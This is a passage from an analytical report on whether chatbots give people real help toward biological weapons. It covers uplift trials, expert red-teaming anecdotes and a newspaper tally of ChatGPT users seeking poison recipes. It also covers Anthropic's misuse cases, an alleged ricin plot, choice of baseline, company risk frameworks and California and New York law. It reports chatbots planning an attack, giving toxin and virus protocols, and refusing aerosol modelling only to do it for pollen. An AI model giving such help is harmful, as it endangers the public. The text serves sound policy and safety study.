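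Shallow learning hardly matters for a single question, because the person can ask again. It could matter a lot over months of laboratory work, when they have to recognise a bad suggestion or react to something unexpected while their hands are full. But this is a guess based on experiments about gardens and sunscreen, not laboratory work. In the one long laboratory trial, the chatbot group learned to grow cells in fewer attempts than the internet group, which would be surprising if chatbots had left them with a poorer understanding of the work.

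### What better models would fix

Better models are more likely to remove wrong advice than the other causes, and 2026 models already seem to have removed some of it. If the recount of the cloning task is roughly right, removing wrong advice could by itself turn a small apparent loss on that task into a sizeable gain.

Better models should also cope better with badly written questions, partly by inferring what the user means and asking for what is missing. But Bean and colleagues found that neither standard medical tests nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how well the chatbots would do with real people. A model that handles researchers' examples of poor prompts may still struggle with a novice who leaves out the one fact that matters because she never noticed it, and a camera over her bench might help her more than a better model would.

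More accurate chatbots will make fewer mistakes, but they will not make people better at spotting the ones that remain. A user who has seen fifty good answers in a row has little reason to check the next one.

Better models also won't make people follow good advice. Suppose novices keep taking the model's answer on 58% of virology questions, as in the earlier estimate, and the model's own score rises from 0.438 to 0.60, about the level of the best models in spring 2026. The novices' score would rise from 0.277 to about 0.37, but the gap between them and the model would widen from 0.16 to 0.23. People might learn to rely on chatbots more as the chatbots improve, though after eight weeks with the models of 2025 they were relying on them less.

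Shallow learning may be the hardest cause to fix if Melumad and Yun are right that it happens because summaries do the reader's work. More accurate summaries would still do that work. Developers could build chatbots that make users think before giving them the answer, but most people who want a result would probably turn that feature off.

Some users already get much more from chatbots than the average novice does. Torres told the Hindustan Times that the field still lacks good data on whether AI helps most when used by experienced laboratory workers or by "AI power users" who know how to get the most out of a model. A trial could test this by adding a third arm that pairs each novice with someone who is skilled with chatbots but knows no biology. If those pairs did much better than novices working alone with the same models, poor use of the chatbots would be the main obstacle, and people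 could overcome it without waiting for a better model.

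## What do conversations with deployed chatbots show?

Volunteers in trials work on tasks set by researchers and presumably wish nobody any harm. Conversations outside trials show what people ask chatbots for their own reasons and how the chatbots answer. In 2026 two newspapers and Anthropic described some of these conversations, and an Indian investigator linked a chatbot to an alleged poisoning plot. Some of the answers were accurate enough to worry specialists. But nobody knows what the same people would have found without a chatbot, so the conversations show little about uplift.

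### What experts found when they went looking

AI companies often hire specialists to look for dangerous answers before they release a model. OpenAI did this with GPT-4, as Gaulkin (2023) describes in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*. The testers thought a key risk was that the model could produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" and put it in terms a non-expert could understand. Nobody rigorously compared GPT-4's speed with that of other research methods. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations spent about ten hours testing GPT-4 on security topics, partly to find out whether it was much more dangerous than Google. She found its detailed, procedural answers "a little bit novel" but not alarming.

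Some people who tested later models were much more worried. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026) draws on more than a dozen conversations that experts shared with the newspaper. It also reports that an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford University microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, to test a chatbot in the summer of 2025, before its release. The chatbot explained how to make a notorious pathogen more dangerous, then planned an attack on the public. Relman said it answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask", with a cunning he found chilling. He has not named the chatbot or the pathogen. The company added some safeguards, but he considered them insufficient.

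Relman's account suggests that a chatbot can raise questions that even a specialist has overlooked. But the unrequested material that disturbed him seems to have been mostly about the attack, not microbiology, and people can miss a chatbot's mistakes outside their own field. Relman knows more about attacks than most microbiologists do, but outsiders cannot check whether the plan would have worked because he has not made it public.

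Kevin Esvelt, who worked on the two chatbot exercises of 2023, gave the newspaper conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In one, Gemini ranked threats to livestock by the economic damage they could do. In another, Claude gave a recipe for a new toxin to sterilise rodents, which Esvelt said a biologist could adapt to people relatively easily. ChatGPT declined to model how biological material would spread through the air, but then modelled it for pollen.

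Another scientist asked Google's Deep Research for a protocol for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and got 8,000 words of instructions. The scientist noticed inaccuracies but thought the answer could still have significantly helped someone who meant harm. Deep Research writes its reports from web searches, so most of the content probably came from public pages, but the tool had found and organized it.

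The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called some of the strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, an expert on biological weapons, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, was also worried about experienced people, but he doubted that an amateur could build a virus, comparing the task to taking apart and reassembling a Swiss watch.

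All of these experts already understood the subject. An expert can fill a gap in the instructions without noticing it and immediately see which of ten suggestions is good. Experts can also misjudge beginners badly, as the virologists did when they forecast the results of the Active Site trial.

Esvelt also chose which transcripts to share. He has warned about synthetic biology for years and has been probing chatbots since at least 2023, so these conversations are presumably among his most alarming. Without knowing how many others were useless or harmless, readers cannot tell how often a chatbot gives such answers.

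### What the companies replied

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished plausible-sounding text from what a person would need to act. Google added that its biologists had found the information in Esvelt's conversations with Gemini to be publicly available and harmless.

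Whether an answer has enough detail depends on who reads it. Text that is useless to a novice may give a trained biologist the information they were missing. Without an experiment, the companies and their critics may never resolve their disagreement about this.

It is much easier to settle whether the information was public, because Google could show a trusted reviewer where each fact appears. The reviewer still would not know whether the user would have found those facts, especially the ones the chatbot offered without being asked.

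Google also said that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests, including the one for the virus protocol. Google would have little reason to refuse if it thought an answer added nothing to what users could find themselves, though it may simply be cautious. Its safeguards may be less reliable than this reply implies, because The New York Times cites a new report that found Google's latest model worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological requests.

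The newspaper is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which it disclosed in the article. The lawsuit has no obvious bearing on the conversations with Google's and Anthropic's chatbots.

### Hundreds of people asking ChatGPT

In July 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of ChatGPT users around the world had asked how to make biological weapons and poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). These people were apparently just using ChatGPT, unlike expert testers, who know the vocabulary and are trying to get a bad answer. OpenAI said that most of the questions were about poisons. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate".

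This is better evidence of what an ordinary user can get than the testers' transcripts are. People often leave out the details a chatbot needs, but some of these users evidently asked well enough to get an accurate answer. However, "some" could mean five conversations or a hundred, and it implies that other answers were less accurate. Many of the users, unlike the specialists, probably could not tell which answers were accurate.

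The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI employees thought even high-school biology students could follow some of the instructions. Herald Business attributes a similar view to the specialists. Either way, this is a guess about how beginners would cope, much like the virologists' forecast, and understanding instructions is easier than carrying them out.

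The number of users is hard to interpret too. Hundreds of people are a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, and some of them may have been students, novelists or people testing the system. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) notes the same uncertainty about similar questions put to other companies' chatbots. There is no comparable count of people who put these questions to a search engine.

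OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities, which US law did not require. It told the *Journal* that it refers such cases to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. If it followed that policy, it decided that none of these cases qualified. That judgment is only partly reassuring, because a company can see what a user asks but usually not what the user does next. OpenAI also said that its safeguards had become much stronger, that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, and that it tests every model before release.

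According to The Decoder, OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because the model could help people with limited education create biological hazards. It lowered the rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals could hinder health researchers.

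The Decoder concludes that it is still unclear whether chatbots create new risks or "simply make it easier to find information that's already out there". But making information easier to find can itself add to the risk, because someone who would have given up on a search may get the answer from a chatbot. It is not known how many of these users would have given up.

### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of risky biological research that the company found on its own platform. The users were working scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and at least four of the five projects had links to a government or military institution. Anthropic did not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries, and said it was not accusing the scientists of intending harm.

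| Research | Help the scientists sought | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more dangerous | Writing a grant application, and later editing research documents | Anthropic's filter blocked the requests about the grant, but Claude helped with the editing |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Planning studies, analysing data, interpreting results and editing | Only older, weaker models helped |
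| How poxviruses evade the immune system | Writing a whole grant application | Claude drafted it in about an hour |
| Venom toxins as possible medicines | Building a catalogue of toxins and software to design new ones | The filter mostly let the work through |
| Redesigning toxins on a computer | Research help and writing progress reports | The filter mostly let the work through |

Most of this work could serve medicine as well as weapons. The poxvirus application, for example, was about weakening the virus. In the last case, however, the scientist asked Claude to keep the descriptions of some toxins and viral proteins vague in official reports, which looks more suspicious. Anthropic points out that scientists may not know the purpose of their own research. The Soviet weapons programme employed thousands of people, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

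Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, goes further than Anthropic did. Jacob Klein, who runs Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called the case "an incredibly nuanced situation". The New York Times' headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, is more careful, and the article explains that Anthropic withheld identifying details partly because it was unsure what the researchers intended.

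Anthropic does not claim that Claude was the scientists' only possible source of this help. The group studying the mosquito-borne virus also had access to other companies' models. In the bird flu case, Anthropic describes the uplift as limited and "primarily clerical". It based that estimate on reading the exchanges and on what it knows about the models' abilities, rather than on a comparison of the scientist's work with and without Claude.

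The clearest benefit was speed. Scientists commonly spend weeks on a grant application, and Claude drafted one in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. Chatbots could also improve the quality of the work, as suggested by trials in which trained biologists wrote much better protocols with a chatbot. But the scientists in these conversations were working on their own projects, so they may have needed less help than the biologists in the trials.

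Anthropic chose the cases because they were especially notable, so they are not a representative sample. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic concluded that the cases were evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude", but of state-linked researchers evading its access controls to use Claude for sensitive work. It used the cases to argue for giving advanced biological help only to approved users. That argument may be sound, but Anthropic also decides which conversations to make public.

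### An alleged poison plot in India

In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor and accused him of trying to make ricin, a lethal plant toxin, for the Islamic State group. (The New York Times dates the arrest to August, but Indian news reports date it to November.) A lead investigator told the Times that the doctor had sought advice on his preparations from ChatGPT and from AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had been looking for information that was already online. Google said it did not know enough to comment.

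Investigators have not shown publicly that the chatbot made a difference. Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case* describes the charges that India's National Investigation Agency brought against the doctor and two other men. The agency alleges that foreign handlers drew the doctor into the plot and guided all three men, and that he turned his home into a secret laboratory. The article does not mention a chatbot. WaterISAC's *Indago Assessment Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025) also describes direct coordination with a handler abroad.

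The doctor had other possible sources of instructions. ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* reports that poisons like this one are common in the literature of the Islamic State branch he allegedly worked for. He also had a medical degree and internet access. An official told ThePrint that the process "seemed to be perfect", but that the doctor had not finished it and the police did not know how pure the product was. Even if the official was right, the doctor could have learned the process from any of these sources.

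The charges are still allegations. According to IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert*, no court had tested them when the agency filed them.

Chat logs and search histories could reveal more about whether the chatbot helped. If the doctor had looked for a particular answer elsewhere, failed to find it, got it from ChatGPT and then changed what he was doing, that would be good evidence that it did. If his handler had already sent him the same instructions, the chatbot probably added little, though it might still have explained them or given him the confidence to continue.

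The same uncertainty arises outside biology. Pearl mentions a report that members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian armed group, asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used the motorcycles in an attack. He points out that a good book on motocross would probably have helped as well, but nobody knows whether the members would have bothered to find one.

### Adding the missing comparison

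Companies could learn more from their stored conversations by sampling those in which users asked dangerous questions. Under tight security, they could give the first message from each to volunteers who know about as much as the users did and have only the internet to help them. Experts could then grade the volunteers' answers and the chatbot's without knowing which were which, and check whether the volunteers had found the facts that the chatbot added without being asked.

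The volunteers should see only the first message. Later questions often depend on the chatbot's answers, so passing them on would give the internet group some of the chatbot's help. Even the first message might help them too much, because a user who has read a lot about the subject may include the right technical term. Volunteers paid for an afternoon may also give up sooner than someone with a grievance, which would make the chatbot look more useful than it was.

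## What should a chatbot be compared with now that AI is part of the internet?

The internet arm of a trial uses a version of the internet that hardly exists outside the trial. Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, for example, both kept AI summaries out of the search results. At home, search engines often show an answer written by a language model above the links, and people can also use a free chatbot or download an open-weight model.

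Researchers still have a good reason to block AI in the control arm. If both arms had it, the trial would probably show little difference between them, and people might conclude that AI adds little. But a gain over an internet without AI does not show what one more chatbot adds to an internet that already has many. At least four baselines are sensible, each suited to a different question.

### Four baselines

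The internet before chatbots is the right baseline for measuring how much AI as a whole has changed what people can do. Most trials try to approximate it by blocking AI, but the rest of the internet has changed too. A volunteer in 2025 could watch videos that did not exist in 2021 and read pages written with a chatbot. The alternatives to chatbots may also have got worse. Tappin points out that once everyone uses chatbots, the friend you would have called may be busy with one, and the same could happen to the people who used to answer questions on forums.

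Today's internet, including its AI, is the better baseline for predicting what would happen if one company withdrew its chatbot, because users would turn to whatever was left. The Oxford medical trial came close to using this baseline by letting its comparison group use whatever they normally would. But the baseline may include the model being tested. Google's search summaries, for example, come from its Gemini models, so a trial of Gemini against ordinary Google searches would partly compare Gemini with itself.

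Comparing a company's chatbot with the best open-weight model shows what the chatbot adds to a model that cannot be withdrawn once released. This comparison suits questions about skilled and determined people, who can run an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. It is less suitable for questions about novices who have never heard of such models.

A company's previous model is the easiest baseline, since the company usually has the old results already. Comparing a new model with it shows what has changed, and therefore whether the company needs to reconsider its safeguards, but cannot show that the previous model was safe.

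One trial can use several baselines. Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview had one arm with only the internet and another with an earlier model, so readers can compare Mythos Preview with either baseline.

### The ratchet

Suppose that 10% of people succeed at some task with the internet as it was before chatbots. A company then releases five models, each of which raises the success rate by a fifth over the one before, to 12%, 14.4%, 17.3%, 20.7% and 24.9%. Each model looks like a minor improvement on its predecessor, but together they multiply the success rate by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5.

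Suppose also that AI search summaries have raised success on today's internet to 14%, and that the best open-weight model is as good as the company's third release. The fifth release then has four different risk ratios.

| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Risk ratio for the fifth release | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet before chatbots | 10% | 2.5 | How much has AI changed? |
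| Today's internet | 14% | 1.8 | What would people lose without this model? |
| Best open-weight model | 17.3% | 1.4 | What does it add to what nobody can recall? |
| Company's fourth release | 20.7% | 1.2 | What has changed since last time? |

The small steps are also hard to detect. A trial would need about 3,800 people per arm for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% success rate from 12%, but only about 100 per arm to distinguish 10% from 24.9%. If the company compared each release with the previous one in a trial of 100 people per arm, there would be a better than even chance that all five trials would find no significant difference. The company could then honestly publish five reassuring results even though the success rate had risen from 10% to 24.9%.

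To avoid this, a company has to compare each new model with the same fixed baseline. Comparing it with rivals' models does not help, because those are improving too, and each company can describe its latest model as a small step beyond what is already on the market.

### When an equally good model is free

The obvious reply is that the past cannot be undone. If a company withholds its fifth release while an equally good model is free to download, people can use that model and still succeed 24.9% of the time. The company will have lost a product without preventing any misuse. This is a strong argument about that company's choice, and a comparison with 2021 does not refute it.

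But the argument assumes that people would switch to the free model. This repeats the sceptics' claim about public articles and has the same weakness. Running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware or a hosting service, and not everyone knows where to start. In the invented example, the free model is only as good as the third release. If half the people would use it and the other half would go back to searching without AI, the average success rate would be (17.3% + 10%) / 2, or about 14%. Withholding the fifth release would then reduce success from 25% to about 14%.

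The argument also concerns one model at a time. *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, an online post written soon after the release of Claude Opus 4, considers open-weight models as a group. It estimates that releasing open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if nobody released such a model and closed models had good safeguards.

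The estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year is very rough. The post puts the deaths from COVID-19 at about 30 million and the added chance of a similar pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. A chance of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires either a chance of about 0.33% or some allowance for worse pandemics. The post still concludes that releasing the models would probably do more good than harm, mainly because outside researchers could use them to study how to control more powerful AI.

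A comparison between one open-weight model and another would miss almost all of the harm, however large it is. If five companies released equally capable models in the same week, each could correctly say that the other four had already made the capability available. A rule based on that comparison would restrict only the company that released first, and only if someone had recognised in time that it was the first.

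OpenAI has written a version of the argument into its policy for dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

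The condition about overall risk is easiest to meet when the rival's model is just as good and free to download. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but its safeguards could still fall to just above that company's level. The announcement would at least let outsiders see that the baseline had changed.

### What the companies compare their models with

OpenAI's main biological threshold uses a baseline with a fixed date. A model reaches the level that OpenAI calls "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, relative to "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so this baseline is in effect the internet before chatbots. Because the date is fixed, OpenAI cannot excuse a new model on the grounds that it is only slightly more helpful than its predecessor.

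Fixing the baseline at a particular date also has a drawback. Once free models exceed the threshold, every good new model will exceed it too. Crossing it would still show that AI has become dangerous, but would no longer help anyone decide which model to worry about.

Under its framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is "net new", meaning that people could not bring about the same outcome with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI again gives 2021 as an example of the date to use for existing tools, and credits Meta's framework with partly informing its criteria. If a company applied this test without a date, the baseline would move, and a capability could count as new one year and as an existing tool two years later without anyone having judged it safe.

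To set a threshold, a company has to choose a baseline and decide how large a gain over it is too large. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, argues that the "High" level is unclear because it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If it means 0.01%, a trial with a hundred people per arm could not show that a model was below the threshold.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, keeps 2021 as the baseline for its second tier of biological and chemical risk. The first tier includes models that offer minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", with no date given. The two baselines were much the same in 2021, but they now differ because a search engine with a built-in language model is much harder for a chatbot to improve on.

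The second tier's examples also show that OpenAI considers more than whether information is public. They include detailed information that a non-specialist would have difficulty getting from the open internet or manuals. This criterion depends on whether people would find the information, so a fact published in a public journal can meet it.

OpenAI may not keep the date, because it announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The reasons it gave concerned cybersecurity and a model that had broken into another company's systems, not biology. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

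Anthropic's threshold in 2025 was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic argued that a company should measure that help by comparing AI with the most easily accessible alternative, "in this case, the internet", and its trials have done so. But for many people in 2026, the most easily accessible alternative to Claude is another chatbot. The same reasoning could now justify comparing Claude with other chatbots, which would be a much more lenient baseline than the one Anthropic has used.

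### "Could not rule it out"

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened their biological safeguards, but none based the decision on a demonstration that its model could help a novice make a weapon.

Anthropic acted first, in May, when it applied its third level of protections (ASL-3) to Claude Opus 4. These included filters that check conversations in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content. Anthropic said it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education. In the company's planning trial, people using the model had scored about two and a half times as high as the internet group, a gain too large to dismiss.

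OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. In the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would treat it as "High" as a precaution. It took the same precaution with the reasoning version of its next main model, according to the system card *GPT-5*. In August, Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose test results had reached an early-warning level. Google DeepMind (2025) says it normally applies protections before a model reaches one of the company's critical levels.

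A trial can fail to rule out an effect without showing that the effect exists. Suppose a company decides that doubling novices' success rate would be too dangerous. If the trial's confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.8 to 1.5, the company can rule out a doubling. If it runs from 2.2 to 4, the trial has shown more than a doubling. If it runs from 0.7 to 2.6, the trial has done neither, and a cautious company keeps its safeguards on.

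The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues estimated the chatbots' effect on a similar task with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a doubling. Sceptics can correctly say that the trial found no uplift on its main measure, and a company whose threshold is a doubling could reply, also correctly, that the trial didn't rule one out. They disagree about who should have to prove their case, and the trial could help them only by providing more data.

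The safeguards of 2025 are therefore poor evidence that chatbots help people make weapons, although people sometimes cite them that way. They are evidence that three companies took the possibility seriously enough to accept some drawbacks. They also don't show that the danger was imaginary, since a company that waits for proof of this kind of harm may not have it until after an attack.

A rule of this kind also gives companies a reason to pay for better tests, because weak tests make it hard to rule anything out. But each company decides for itself what counts as ruling something out. The post about open-weight models argues that nobody could confidently rule out substantial help from o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 either, and it estimates a chance of perhaps 35% that o3 could provide such help. The companies had released all three without the stronger safeguards.

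OpenAI has since given a cybersecurity example of the difference. In August 2026 it announced that its Astra model might have reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it believed the model did meet that level. In biology, OpenAI was still treating new versions of its models as "High" that summer, according to its *GPT-5.6 August update*.

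### What the law counts as public

Lawmakers have had to choose baselines too. California's first attempt, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have barred companies from releasing very large models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill did not count harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

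The state's next attempt, *California SB 53* (2025), became law. It requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk" and to summarise the results when they release a model. One such risk is that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The definition excludes risks from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). Legislators added this exclusion by amendment, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

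The exclusion in SB 53 removes certain risks from those that companies must assess and report, but it doesn't permit or forbid any answer. The exclusion in SB 1047 would have mattered more, because it would have helped determine whether a company could release a model.

The two texts also treat AI differently. SB 1047 allowed any public source except a "covered" model, which at first meant one that took enormous computing power and cost more than $100 million to train, or an expensive adaptation of such a model. So a company could have pointed to a cheaper open-weight model that gave the same answer. SB 53 prevents this by excluding all foundation models, whatever they cost. Practically every chatbot runs on one, so the baseline is close to the internet before chatbots.

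The law still leaves a gap, because a website where someone posts a chatbot's answer is arguably a source other than a foundation model. As such text makes up more of the web, more of what chatbots produce could count as public under the law, and the baseline would rise without anyone amending the law.

New York's amendment to its RAISE Act, published by the State Senate, repeats California's exclusion word for word. The governor had reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace its original text entirely with California's law, and the compromise kept only some of the original provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

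The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, does not appear to have a similar exclusion. OpenAI's governance framework, written partly to meet the code, describes the risk as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". A chatbot could lower those barriers by finding and explaining information that is entirely public.

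The code does allow one comparison between models. OpenAI's framework states that the company need not update its safety report on a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code. This saves pointless paperwork, but small increases in risk may build up unnoticed if companies compare each new model only with the previous release. The total increase will be visible if they keep comparing new models with the same fully tested one.

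### A new answer made of public parts

The wording of these exclusions matters most when every fact in an answer is public but the answer itself is not. A harmless example would be a chatbot reaching Swanson's conclusion about fish oil before he did. He pieced it together from two separate sets of medical papers.

On the natural reading of SB 53, the exclusion would not apply, because the information in the answer is the conclusion, and no source stated it in any form. A company could reply that "information", which the law does not define, means the separate facts, and that each sentence leading up to the conclusion matched something in print. The law refers to "a source", which suggests one place where a reader could find roughly the same thing, but courts often read the singular in a statute to include the plural. The phrase "substantially similar form" better supports the natural reading,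 since facts scattered over two sets of journals do not have the form of a conclusion.

SB 1047 would have been less clear, because an ordinary person could have obtained both sets of papers but would have had to suspect a link between them and understand them to reach the conclusion. Whether that makes the conclusion "reasonably" accessible depends on how much work an ordinary person can reasonably do.

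The order reverses for a fact buried in one specialist paper. Here is how the wording would probably apply to four kinds of answer.

| What the chatbot does | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats an encyclopaedia entry | Excluded | Excluded |
| Repeats a fact from one obscure paper | Unclear, since an ordinary person might never find it | Probably excluded |
| Explains that paper in plain language | Unclear, for the same reason | Unclear, since the form has changed |
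| Combines papers into a conclusion that none states | Unclear | Probably not excluded |

SB 53 therefore mostly exempts retrieval but still covers interpolation. That line makes sense if the worry is about new combinations. It fits less well with the evidence that novices often fail to find or understand what a single paper already states, because many of them need the kind of help described in the second row. The exclusion also usually wouldn't cover an answer about the user's own failed experiment, since nobody else has published a diagnosis of it.

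Companies will interpret the wording first, because they write the risk assessments. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that sincerely treated a new combination of public facts as public information might well qualify for that exemption. Legislators could remove the doubt by adding a sentence on whether "information" means the separate facts or the whole answer.
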